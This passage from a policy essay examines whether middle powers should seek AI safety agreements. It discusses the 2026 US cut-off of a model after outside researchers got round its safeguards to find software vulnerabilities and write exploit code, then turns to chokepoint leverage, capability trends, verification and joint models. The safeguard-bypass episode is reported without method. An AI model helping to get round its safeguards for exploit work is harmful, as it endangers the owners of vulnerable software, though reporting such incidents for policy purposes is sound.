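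A report by researchers at Amazon prompted the directive. They had got round Fable's safeguards and used the model to find software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious this was. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports that Amazon and five other companies had found a way to reach the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the technique exposed no such abilities, and that several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities in the company's tests. Agencies within the department that issued the directive had tested and approved Fable only days before its launch, according to people who spoke to The Irish Times (*Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration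 freezes its top AI models*, 2026).

America's allies had little success in changing the decision. The British government spent the weekend lobbying for an exemption. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that the reply was "zero chance". The European Commission asked that emergency measures not discriminate against partners. At a summit in France, G7 leaders discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models.

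On 26 June the US government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, and had offered US agencies earlier and wider access to future models. Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, while foreign partners were still waiting for Mythos.

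The uncertainty continued after the controls ended. The Commerce Department can withdraw access again when it sees fit, as Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) points out. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first giving it to the British institute to test, although comparable American bodies had received it. The Financial Times called this the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. In October a British newspaper reported that the Trump administration had asked developers not to share new models with the institute before release but had now dropped the request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration had still not published its framework for new models,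 and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as unknown whether the framework prevents sharing with foreign governments.

### What the cut-off shows about dependence

The episode shows that one government can end the whole world's access to a leading model within hours, and that close allies may get neither a warning nor an exemption. Britain lost access even though it had a defence alliance with the United States and a respected testing institute that had worked on the model.

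The damage was small, however. A week into the suspension, AI Frontiers argued that Europe was not much worse off, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Fable and remained available, and open-weight models were only months behind. Few European public services had come to rely on American models, with cyber-defence the main exception.

The episode is also weak evidence that Washington would use AI to coerce its allies, because American users lost access too. According to AI Frontiers, the government plausibly wanted to block Fable for everybody and used export controls because they were the available tool. But the episode does show that foreign access can be revoked, which lowers the value of any patron's promise of access.

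Leicht had predicted something like it about a month earlier in *Cut Off*, for reasons that have little to do with any one president. Developers will want to keep hacking and biological abilities away from criminals and to stop distillation, in which a rival trains a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Computing power is scarce, so serving a foreign customer can mean turning away an American one. And once a government controls access for security reasons, it can use that control in trade disputes.

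The harm from a future cut-off would depend on the gap between the best AI systems and open or cheap alternatives, which Winter-Levy (2026) calls the frontier premium in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*. In June the gap was small for most purposes. If it widens while progress speeds up, Winter-Levy expects tighter American restrictions and a world divided into AI haves and have-nots.

European politicians responded mainly by calling for AI of their own. The former French prime minister Édouard Philippe compared AI to electricity and warned that whoever controls infrastructure can unplug it. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, warned against relying too heavily on a few American providers. Fear of losing access to a powerful model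 is a reason to build or diversify, but it doesn't lead directly to an agreement on safety, as fear of the model itself does.

### Premise 5: A joint agreement would improve a middle power's prospects

An agreement that slowed the race or made it safer would reduce the chances of war and of losing control of AI, the two dangers that choosing a patron leaves in place. A middle power would also give up much less than a leader by agreeing that nobody should race. In the starting case, the patron has a 28 per cent chance (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.7) of winning safely and taking first place in the world, while its ally has a 17 per cent chance of keeping what it already has.

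This comparison is the core of the claim that middle powers have stronger reasons than the leaders to seek an agreement, though the leaders could also have reasons to seek one. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries in general to a moratorium on superintelligence. If that is right, middle powers would be pushing for something the leaders might eventually want too.

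But an agreement that nobody keeps has no value, and seeking one may annoy the patron. Suppose a middle power has an 80 per cent chance of staying safe and independent if it seeks an agreement and succeeds, 10 per cent if it tries and fails, and 17 per cent if it stays loyal to its patron. If the attempt succeeds with probability q, seeking an agreement gives the state an overall chance of 0.8q + 0.1(1 − q). This is better than staying loyal whenever q is above about 10 per cent.

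These numbers are also invented, and the threshold changes with the dangers. If the wager is worth 41 per cent and a failed attempt cuts it to 30, q must exceed about 21 per cent. A government's decision therefore depends on how dangerous it thinks the race is and whether it believes middle powers can bring about an agreement. The most developed objection to the fifth premise challenges that belief.

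### The national-interest objection

Leicht argues that middle powers have little influence over the United States and should not use it to restrain American developers. A government that presses Washington on frontier safety has less influence left for negotiating over trade, defence or its own access to AI. The whole world would benefit from restraint, but the government that asked for it would face the retaliation.

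Leicht also thinks the record is poor. The EU has repeatedly delayed enforcing its AI Act, and a developer that found the rules too burdensome could ask the US administration for help. He believes most people who make decisions about AI have not noticed a call at the United Nations for "red lines" on it. Conjecture and another safety organisation, ControlAI, have proposed a binding agreement that middle powers would start without the superpowers. Leicht thinks the proposal honestly states what success would take, but that this makes it impossible to sell, because any member could gain a great deal by defecting.

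Leicht also argues that campaigners who ask a country to put the world's interests before its own lose the trust of its government and their influence on matters where they could help. In the United States, the link with foreign regulation helps opponents dismiss safety rules as European.

Leicht argues that middle powers should put resilience and growth first. The EU cannot control what American companies train, but it can make itself more resilient by paying for defences against the results. Growth matters because automation could move income from workers in a middle power to AI companies in America. The US government could tax those companies and support Americans who lost their jobs, but the middle power's government would be left with unemployed workers and a shrinking tax base. Leicht says that a growth gap of 3 percentage points leads to jokes about poor Europeans, but that a gap of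 10 or more would threaten a country's future.

The objection is strong against attempts to control American developers from outside. It is weaker against joint testing or the sharing of incident reports, which also help a government to defend its own citizens. Domestic resilience also does not reduce the risk of losing control of ASI. Leicht would answer that middle powers cannot reduce that risk anyway, so they should work on what they can change. This amounts to setting q close to zero in the calculation above. Someone who shared his view of the dangers but put q at 20 per cent could reasonably reach the opposite conclusion.

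Leicht allows that middle powers might regain influence over AI development if they became strong enough to serve as a third centre of power. This would take years of investment, and there might not be enough time if ASI is close.

### Who would receive the benefits of AI

A world without an agreement could also make middle powers very rich, although the argument so far has treated it as mainly dangerous for them. Forethought's optimistic case is that companies that produce a general-purpose technology often keep only a small part of the value it creates, especially if several of them compete on price. The rest goes to the owners of whatever the technology has to work with, such as factories, skilled staff, brands and supplier relationships, most of which are outside the United States.

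As an illustration, if AI developers kept 20 per cent of the surplus and 70 per cent of the complementary assets were abroad, foreigners would receive 56 per cent of the total (0.8 × 0.7). With shares like these, a German manufacturer could gain more from American AI than the company that trained it, and an agreement that held back frontier models would cost Germany money.

The optimistic case depends on access to AI, which the June episode showed to be insecure. It also depends on AI continuing to need people, and factories that AI companies do not own. If AI could design, run and eventually build the factories, these complementary assets would lose much of their value. Forethought's own scenario, in which America produces 99 per cent of world output, assumes something similar. The surplus argument is therefore strongest for AI somewhat better than today's and weakest for ASI.

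This suggests that a middle power should care about what an agreement limits. Katzke and Futerman note that a state can pursue general technological advantage without racing to ASI. A limit on ASI alone would preserve most of the commercial surplus, if negotiators could define the limit and inspectors could check it. A broad ban on large training runs would give up more of that surplus.

### Governments that doubt ASI is near

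According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), people who dismiss the prospect of superintelligence see AI development as an ordinary technological race. They think countries should stay competitive for the usual economic and strategic reasons, and that AI does not call for the kind of coordination that states apply to nuclear weapons.

On that view, the second premise covers only fraud, hacking and similar harms, and the fourth is much weaker because relying on an American supplier is a normal commercial risk. The five-premise argument can still modestly support shared testing or warnings, but it no longer supports binding limits on what developers may train.

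Doubt of this kind may be common. In his newsletter *Threading the Needle*, Leicht has warned that middle powers underestimate the pace of AI progress. If he is right, they have a stronger interest in an agreement than their policies reflect, and evidence about the technology could change those policies faster than diplomacy could. A government could also overestimate how soon ASI will arrive and give up years of growth for protection it does not yet need.

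### Where the incentive may be strongest

States on good terms with a leading AI power can cooperate more easily, but they also have the best alternative to an agreement, which is privileged access to the leader's AI. The incentive to seek an agreement may therefore be strongest among states that are neither close to a leader nor hostile to it, though this inference from the five premises needs testing.

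Suppose that an agreement is worth 5 to every state but requires giving up any special deal with a leading AI state. A close ally whose special deal is worth 4 gains only 1 from joining. A state whose best alternative is worth 1 gains 4. A hostile state may also have an alternative worth only 1, but if fear of its rival's gains lowers the agreement's value to it by 4, it gains nothing. This assumes that a state cannot have both the agreement and a special deal. If Washington let its allies join a safety agreement and keep their special access, being a close ally would not weaken a state's incentive to join.

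The Emirates, which already have privileged access, fit the pattern. After the June cut-off, Omran Sharaf, their assistant foreign minister for advanced technology, asked for a place in the American system of controls. He told Axios that the United States should include trusted partners in the process so that they could apply similar standards instead of having controls imposed on them.

Britain fits this inference less clearly. It first responded in June by asking for an exemption, as the inference would predict for a close ally. The refusal showed that its special access was worth less than it had seemed, which should have made an agreement more attractive. That access became more valuable again in October, when the Trump administration dropped its objection to British testing. Britain's incentive to seek an agreement therefore seems to vary from month to month with American policy.

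The EU is less close to the United States than the Emirates are, and keener on binding rules. Its spokesman said that European legislation was "not up for negotiation". Yet it has still looked for a special deal. It too was pressing Anthropic for access to Mythos, and in June it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure the AI supply chain.

India should have much to gain from an agreement because it is allied with neither leader. In February 2026 it hosted a summit in New Delhi where a possible middle-power coalition was a prominent subject, but it also joined Pax Silica there. Singapore is hostile to neither leader and can buy from both, and a state with two willing suppliers may have a better alternative to an agreement than an ally with one.

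Russia is among the middle powers most hostile to the United States. It has no American access to lose, but its hostility makes an agreement harder to reach.

The cases give the inference limited support. The Emirates and Russia behave roughly as it predicts, but India and the EU, which should be near the peak, sought American partnership as well as cooperation with their peers. The deciding factor seems to be how good and how secure a state's alternative is, and diplomatic closeness is only a rough guide to that. None of these governments has had to choose between privileged access and a binding safety agreement, so their conduct shows what they asked for first but not what they would give up.

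## What leverage middle powers have, and why it may shrink

Middle powers that start a safety agreement without the United States and China would have to bring them in later, or at least influence what they do. One way to do this is to use leverage, the ability to harm another state or withhold a benefit from it.

Leverage is different from credibility, which is whether others believe a state will do what it says. The Netherlands has leverage because the most advanced chip factories depend on ASML's machines, but few people would believe a Dutch threat to stop selling them to allies. Other governments might trust a small neutral country to host fair talks even if it supplies nothing that a leading AI power needs.

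### What a threat can achieve

Suppose a middle power threatens to cut off a supply unless a leading AI power meets a demand. The leading power can compare its loss from giving in, D, with its expected loss from refusing, p × C × T, where p is the probability that the middle power carries out its threat, C is the damage the cutoff would do per year, and T is the number of years the leading power would need to find a replacement.

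If C = 50 and T = 3, a cut-off costs the leader 150, so it should accept a demand that costs 30 when p, the probability that the threat is carried out, is above 20 per cent. If new factories at home reduce C to 20 and T to 1, a cut-off costs only 20, and the leader can refuse the same demand even if it is sure the cut-off will happen. The middle power's own losses affect p, since governments rarely carry out threats that would ruin their economies.

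The size of the demand matters as much as the amount of leverage. A leader gives up little by selling an ally access to a model, and may earn money from it. Giving up ASI could mean giving up first place in the world, and if the leader values that loss, D, at 200, the original threat fails even when p is 1. Leverage that can win access may therefore be much too weak to win a safety agreement. A leader that had come to fear ASI would put D far lower, so evidence of the danger could achieve more than a threat.

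### Chips, sites, people and support

The replacement times below are rough judgements, and a crash programme could shorten some of them.

| What a state could withhold | Main holders | How quickly a leading power could replace it | Cost to the holder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced lithography machines | Netherlands, with German optics | A decade or more, though existing machines keep running | Lost sales and American retaliation |
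| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | Several years | Damage to its largest export industry |
| Advanced chip making | Taiwan | Several years, and the US has started | Lost exports, perhaps lost protection |
| Data-centre sites and energy | UAE, Canada, Nordic countries | Months to a few years | Lost investment |
| Consumer markets | EU, India, Japan | No substitute, but a developer may manage without one | Its own firms and citizens lose access |
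| Talent | Britain, Canada, France, India | Quickly, if researchers can move | Researchers leave |
| Diplomatic support | Most states | Quickly, except where a state's export controls matter | Weaker security ties |

Lithography machines print circuit patterns onto silicon. The Dutch company ASML needed about twenty years to bring its most advanced type into mass production, and Barnett notes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that new chip-making processes have historically taken decades to mature. But most of these machines go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea that supply American companies, so a Dutch embargo aimed at the United States would first hit two other middle powers. It would also work slowly, because the factories could keep using their existing machines until they needed parts and repairs.

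The Netherlands has already used this leverage against China. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell its most advanced machines there, so it has no supply of them to cut off. The ban has made advanced chips harder for China to produce, but Chinese models have stayed close to American ones, and China now has a strong reason to develop its own machines.

High-bandwidth memory consists of stacked memory chips that feed data to an AI processor. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make almost all of it. Micron could not soon replace what the Korean companies produce, but because of Micron, the United States depends less on foreign suppliers for this memory than for lithography.

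Taiwan could harm the United States fastest by withholding chips, since TSMC makes the processors that Nvidia and other American companies design. But TSMC has produced advanced chips in Arizona since late 2024, which gives the United States the beginnings of a domestic supply. Taiwan also relies on American help to deter a Chinese attack, so a Taiwanese embargo on the United States is very hard to imagine.

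All three states would have to expect retaliation. Brookings lists several American options, including new licence conditions on AI processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology. Brookings advises Europe, Japan and South Korea not to use their supplies as leverage at all. It sees mutual dependence as a reason for restraint on all sides.

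RAND's *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* predicts that the gap between middle powers and great powers may grow, but that the leading countries will still need outside resources and partners. If so, middle powers could use chokepoints to help deter Washington from cutting off its suppliers, a more modest aim than forcing American companies to change how they train models.

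Data-centre sites and energy are easier to replace, because a company that one country turns away can build in another. Forethought nonetheless suggests that middle powers host secure data centres for frontier companies in return for guaranteed access to their models. Computing power abroad would also give the companies more bargaining power with their own government.

Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that such proposals would make Europe more dependent on the American laboratories to which it offered permits, energy subsidies and tax breaks. The June cut-off supports her argument, because it showed that an American company cannot guarantee access that its government may forbid. A host government could still seize a data centre, but it would have little use for the hardware without models, software and maintenance from the United States.

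Talent is hard for a government to withhold because researchers can leave. A reader of Forethought's essay pointed out that Google DeepMind and the chip designer Arm are still British-registered companies, which Britain could in principle take over. But many of DeepMind's researchers could then resign and take jobs in California.

Diplomatic support is worth most when a leading power needs a particular state. American controls on chip-making equipment for China work much better when the Netherlands and Japan take part, as both have since 2023. Rivalry between leading powers can also give influence to states outside the chip industry. According to Fortune's *'Everyone is hedging.'* (2026), Kazakhstan is attracting investment from both the United States and China, though its position is "very precarious". A state that offers its support to two rivals in exchange for benefits can lose the backing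 of both if either demands that it choose.

### The EU AI Act as a test of market power

The EU supplies little of the hardware behind AI apart from ASML's machines and their components, but it has hundreds of millions of prosperous customers. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to anyone who offers a model on the European market, wherever the developer is based. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess serious risks, report major incidents and protect their models from theft. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and order it to withdraw a model.

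On paper, the leverage has worked. Most leading American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the code of practice that explains how to comply with the Act. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Leicht, who is generally sceptical of the Act, calls that chapter a very effective way of putting the Act's safety rules into practice.

It is less clear that the Act has changed how anyone develops AI. California already requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents, and Leicht doubts that the European rules add much. A real test would be a costly rule that developers would not otherwise follow, and Leicht expects the EU to back down from such a rule under American pressure.

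A developer can also withhold its products from a market. In 2024 Meta said it would not release an AI model that handled images as well as text in the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. The revenue a company loses by leaving depends on the supply of computing power. If the company earns 20 per cent of its revenue in the EU and has capacity to spare, it loses all of that revenue. If computing power is scarce and the company can sell three-quarters of the capacity that served the EU to customers elsewhere at the same price, it loses only 5 per cent of its revenue. The EU would then have less leverage even though its market had not shrunk.

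Leicht thinks Europe's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, became established before political resistance could build, and that this is harder to repeat now that politicians are paying attention. The AI Act shows that a large market can still get foreign developers to accept transparency rules, but there is no comparable evidence for a rule that would make them delay or abandon a frontier model.

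### When chokepoints matter most

Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment argue that a middle power's best strategy depends on how fast frontier AI improves and on the frontier premium, which is the best systems' lead over open or cheap ones. Combining fast or slow progress with a large or small premium gives four possible worlds, which they call Chokepoint World, Tiered Access, Transform or Die, and Adopt for Advantage.

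In Chokepoint World, progress is fast and the premium is large. One company or a small group builds systems that others cannot easily copy, partly because developers learn to prevent distillation. The United States keeps its lead in chips, and the gap between American and Chinese systems widens. Security agencies then press for limits on who may use models with strong military and hacking abilities. A country with nothing to bargain with could lose access to technology that its economy and armed forces need.

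Tiered Access fits a large premium and slow progress, where a leader can ration its best systems among allies but countries outside that group have time to adjust. Transform or Die fits rapid progress that reaches everyone cheaply, so a country falls behind if its companies and government cannot change quickly enough.

Adopt for Advantage fits slow progress and a small premium, where success depends mostly on using AI well. Leicht and Ball (2026), in *The Race Worth Winning*, think this is the race in which middle powers can compete and even lead. It is still uncertain how many uses need frontier AI. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* identifies which uses need it, and which can rely on "good enough" AI, as a critical question for national plans.

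Winter-Levy considers leverage at chokepoints valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that threaten middle powers most. That judgement concerns access to AI, but chokepoints can also give leverage over safety. If only a few companies can build dangerous systems, and they all need the same machines, whoever supplies the machines has some influence over those companies. Withholding machines comes too late once anyone can download a system almost as good. Barnett estimates that a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 specialised chips to train, but can then run on a handful.

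Progress is currently fast, but in June the premium was small enough that Europe lost little from the cut-off. Winter-Levy says the world may move between the four combinations, and warns that the two variables are linked, because using huge amounts of computing power could both speed up progress and widen the leader's advantage. A state that waits until it is clearly in Chokepoint World will probably not have time to build a chokepoint. Taiwan began investing in semiconductors several decades before AI made its factories important.

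### Forethought's bargain with the United States

Forethought's bargaining plan assumes that the United States will probably develop superintelligence first but cannot be sure of beating China. Britain, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan would support the United States with chips, diplomacy and military cooperation. In return, their companies would get frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies, and their armed forces would get access comparable to the American military's.

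Several other measures would make a cut-off more damaging to American AI developers. Middle powers could use American AI so widely that developers would lose a lot of revenue from a cut-off, and they could buy large stakes in AI companies in exchange for guarantees. They could also build factories, robots and power supplies that advanced AI would need. The drawback of widespread use is that a country whose hospitals and banks run on American models would suffer more from a cut-off than the company supplying the models.

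The plan requires middle powers to have a credible alternative to supporting the United States, which has no reason to offer anything in return for support it will get anyway. Forethought concludes that the only alternative is China, and that middle powers should be prepared to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead if Washington refuses access and Beijing offers it. Forethought concedes that politicians are far from considering this now, but thinks opinion could change as governments come to understand powerful AI.

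Carrying out the threat would be close to self-destructive for some of these states. Taiwan would be arming China, which claims its territory, and Japan would be strengthening a rival in a territorial dispute. The Netherlands is safer from China, but American export rules limit ASML's sales to the country. The United States knows that a government might prefer poor access to American AI to any of these outcomes.

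The value of the Chinese alternative also changes with the frontier premium. While the premium is small, a middle power can download nearly equivalent Chinese models for very little, as Brookings points out, without changing sides. If American models pull far ahead, China has less to offer when access matters most. The threat to turn to China could still worry Washington then, because Dutch machines and Taiwanese chips might help China catch up, but a closer race would be dangerous for the middle powers too.

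Even a successful bargain might not last, because the United States could break it once superintelligence made allies unnecessary. Forethought suggests that allies demand a means of destroying American data centres if their access ends, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. No American government would readily agree to that today. Forethought's plan also includes demanding a slowdown if the United States is heading for total dominance, but it expects that Washington might refuse.

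### The case for acting soon

Middle powers lose leverage if leading powers start making what they now buy from them. The United States is paying for chip factories at home, and China is doing so even more urgently. Each new factory lowers both C and T in the earlier formula. A threat that would have meant three difficult years for a leading power in 2026 might be only a minor problem by 2032.

Automated AI research could similarly reduce the leverage that comes from talent, because a country's ability to attract or train leading researchers will matter less once AI systems can do their work. The effect on chips is harder to predict. If computing power limits what automated researchers can achieve, chips will become more valuable, and so will the ability to withhold them. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, considers such a limit plausible, although it has not yet stopped AI from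 speeding up research. Chip-making states might therefore have the most leverage shortly before the race is decided, but they would have very little time to use it.

Recent measurements make that prospect less remote. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), a report for the testing organisation METR, found that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, which is about a tenfold increase each year. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, while the best time horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. By comparison, the EU took more than three years to turn its proposal for an AI Act into a law in force.

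The speed of the trend seems more reliable than the time horizon estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, an error of that size amounts to about four months of progress, which would not give a slow negotiation enough extra time.

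METR also estimated that Anthropic's AI capabilities are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). After this estimate, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI able to replace a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. One of them had previously given it a 50 per cent chance of arriving before 2029.

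States may also find it easier to make commitments before they know who will win. Suppose each leading AI power values winning the race at 100, losing at −100 and a fair agreement at 20. With an even chance of winning, racing is worth 0 on average, so both should sign. A power that puts its chances above 60 per cent should refuse. But both governments may be overconfident from the start, and if each thinks it has a 65 per cent chance of winning, neither will sign.

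Middle powers know they are unlikely to win the AI race, but they do not yet know which of them will receive special access to the winner's AI. They may find it easier to agree on common duties while that is uncertain. Once Washington has sorted its partners into tiers of access, those near the top will have more to lose by joining the others.

### The closing window for restraint

Barnett asks the broader question of whether the major governments would still be able to restrain frontier AI if they eventually decided it was too dangerous. He considers a version of the training limits that Scher and colleagues propose, with AI chips moved into monitored data centres so that states can verify each other's compliance.

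He identifies fifteen ways in which governments could lose this option and classes five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model and the discovery of more efficient training methods. Estimates suggest that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the lower rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 3,700 in three years. At the higher rate, it would take only one, and a limit on computing power could no longer work.

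Deleting a dangerous model would not solve the problem, because nobody can reliably prove to other states that no copies remain. Barnett therefore wants governments to prevent anyone from training such a model. He also warns that governments may not recognise a point of no return until they have passed it.

Middle powers could lose their leverage even if this window stays open. If all advanced chip making moved to the United States, the American government could still track chips, perhaps more easily than now, but Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would have lost most of their say in how it did so. Barnett wants the supply chain to stay concentrated for the sake of restraint in general. Which trustworthy state controls the chain matters less for that purpose, but it matters a great deal to a middle power.

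### The case for waiting

Some evidence suggests that governments have more time. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares forecasts based on METR's tests with data from inside OpenAI and Google. The forecast length of tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time is 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. At METR's rate of doubling, a factor of 33 equals about 18 months of progress. Naam also finds that OpenAI's figure grew much more slowly than forecast between June and October, so the real delay could be longer and still increasing.

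Governments that wait may learn which view is right and write better rules. Leicht describes the AI Act as a snapshot of the best and worst assumptions of 2023. Limits on training could also become outdated, because developers can make a model more capable by letting it work longer on each question. An agreement that set the wrong limit could slow useful work without stopping dangerous work, and dozens of governments would then have to agree on a correction.

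But waiting helps governments only if they get more information in the meantime. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the investigators had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. The Canadian or Japanese government could wait another year and still not see the most important data.

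Imposing strict limits on AI is also a separate decision from preserving the means to impose them later. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that AI will need strict limits, that they would then do 50 units of good, and that unnecessary limits would do 20 units of harm. Imposing them now is worth 0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 20 = 1. Waiting a year to find out whether they are needed is worth 0.3 × 50 = 15 if they can still be imposed then, or 15(1 − x) if there is a probability x that they can't. Spending 2 now to track chips is worth 15 − 2 = 13, assuming this keeps the option open. Doing nothing for a year is better only if x is below about 13 per cent.

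The figures are invented, but they show how someone could reject an immediate ban and still want to begin work on monitoring now. Barnett recommends recording where AI chips are, developing ways to check what they are doing and requiring developers to report dangerous capabilities. He considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Companies in Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make most of the new chips, the memory they use and the machines needed to produce them. Those governments could begin keeping shared records without threatening to cut off anyone's supply, though they could not continue unless the United States at least tolerated it.

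## Forms of cooperation, from declarations to binding agreements

The term "cooperation on AI" covers such a wide range of arrangements that it obscures how little some of them require of governments. Governments already have some loose arrangements, and sharing records of where AI chips go would be a modest step beyond those. Researchers have proposed much more demanding agreements, up to treaties that would allow members to attack a data centre.

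### Three tests of tightness

An agreement is tighter when its members' duties are legally binding, when someone checks that they comply, and when those that breach it face consequences.

The last two questions are linked. If a government would gain g from cheating, has a probability d of being caught and would then lose c, it has a selfish reason to comply only when d × c is greater than g. If g is 10 and inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to exceed 20. If there are no inspectors or no penalty, d × c is zero and the agreement depends on goodwill.

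The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 imposes binding duties but has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it while secretly running a huge germ-weapons programme. Under the Paris climate agreement, governments must report on their emissions and experts review the reports, but a country that misses its own target faces no penalty.

Declarations on AI fail all three tests. In the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, the EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed that frontier AI carries serious risks and that they should work together on them. The Paris Call of November 2026 is also voluntary, and Britain's "Manchester Compact" is still a proposal.

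### Shared science and testing

The *International AI Safety Report* grew out of the Bletchley summit. It recommends no policies, so governments have nothing to comply with. China backed the second edition, in February 2026, but the United States declined to.

The United Nations now has its own scientific panel, which published a preliminary report in July 2026, days before a first global dialogue on AI governance in Geneva. The panel warned that it may be too late to act by the time evidence of a danger is clear, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Better science can help governments see that they face a common danger, which matters a lot if the race is a trust dilemma, but it cannot show them whether a rival is holding back.

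Joint testing goes a step further. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* presents the new name as a change of focus and says Britain has become the coordinator.

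The network finished its first guidance document in July 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), it covers how to choose benchmarks, make two laboratories' results comparable and get a model to perform at its best. Shared guidance is useful because governments that measure the same model differently will disagree about how dangerous it is. But this guidance is voluntary and meant for outside testers. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said its AI centre, the American member of the network, would use the discussions there to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement.

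The network therefore fails the same three tests as the declarations. For example, Britain's institute, the network's best-known member, has no legal power to make a company hand over a model (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). So the White House broke no agreement when it asked developers in September 2026 to hold new models back from the institute. The reason an official gave was "Because they're American companies" (Politico, quoted in Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The institute regained access after 17 days.

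If the United States left the network, the other nine members could still test any model once it was on sale or its weights were public. They would also keep shared tools such as Inspect, the British institute's free testing software, which several national institutes already use. But they would probably lose the chance to find dangerous abilities before release. They could regain some of that chance by law if each required testing by any one member before a frontier model could be sold in its market. This would be a binding duty with a penalty for breaking it, but it would fall on companies and would not cover models that a developer used only inside its own laboratory.

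### A joint frontier model

Middle powers could also build a frontier model together. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), published by a research initiative at Oxford University, makes the fullest case for this. It focuses on "bridge powers", countries with substantial talent, data and computing power for AI but not enough to stay at the frontier alone. These countries can now either buy American or Chinese AI and become dependent, or avoid it and fall behind. The blueprint proposes a partnership with a few core research sites, contributions in money or in kind, and licences to use the resulting models. Its precedents include Airbus and CERN, the European physics laboratory.

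The economic argument is that training a model is a fixed cost, the same whether one country uses it or twenty, while the cost of running it grows with the number of users. The blueprint projects that in 2028 a leading training run will cost $6.6 billion and a leading computing cluster $20.6 billion. If staff, electricity and failed experiments doubled the cost of the cluster to about $41 billion, the total would be roughly 0.2 per cent of the annual output of the G7 countries other than the United States.

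Those projections already look low. They extend past trends and put the cost of a leading training run at about $1.15 billion in 2026, but the blueprint notes that Anthropic's chief executive expected $5–10 billion. The blueprint also estimated American companies' spending on AI infrastructure at over $300 billion in 2025. Just four of those companies plan more than twice that in capital spending in 2026, though not all of it is for AI.

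Public programmes in the bridge powers are much smaller. *Punctuated Equilibria in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists $1.5 billion for AI chips in Japan and about 10,300 crore rupees, a little over $1 billion, for India's national AI mission. France has €109 billion of investment commitments, but much of this is private and foreign money that the French government could not simply assign to a joint project. Some of the bridge powers' capital has also gone into American projects. MGX, an Emirati fund, is a partner in Stargate, an American data-centre project with a planned $500 billion over four years, according to *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026).

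The blueprint's claim about pooled computing power holds only in a weaker form. In October 2025 the G7 countries other than the United States had AI clusters equivalent to about 79,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, against 1,079,000 in the United States. The blueprint assumed that Europe would have five gigafactories with at least 100,000 chips each by 2027. Half a million chips would probably be enough to train a model that would have been competitive in 2025. But the Commission opened the tender for the gigafactories only in July 2026, so 2027 looks very optimistic, and leading models will have advanced by then. Abecassis and colleagues concede that keeping up would probably take much more investment.

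They also concede that the chips would have to be American for now. After the June cut-off, a State Department representative told The National that "ensuring American technology dominance" was compatible with protecting critical technologies (*At the US Institute of Peace, the US announced new initiatives*, 2026). Given that aim, the US government might not license half a million chips for a project meant to end its allies' dependence on the United States.

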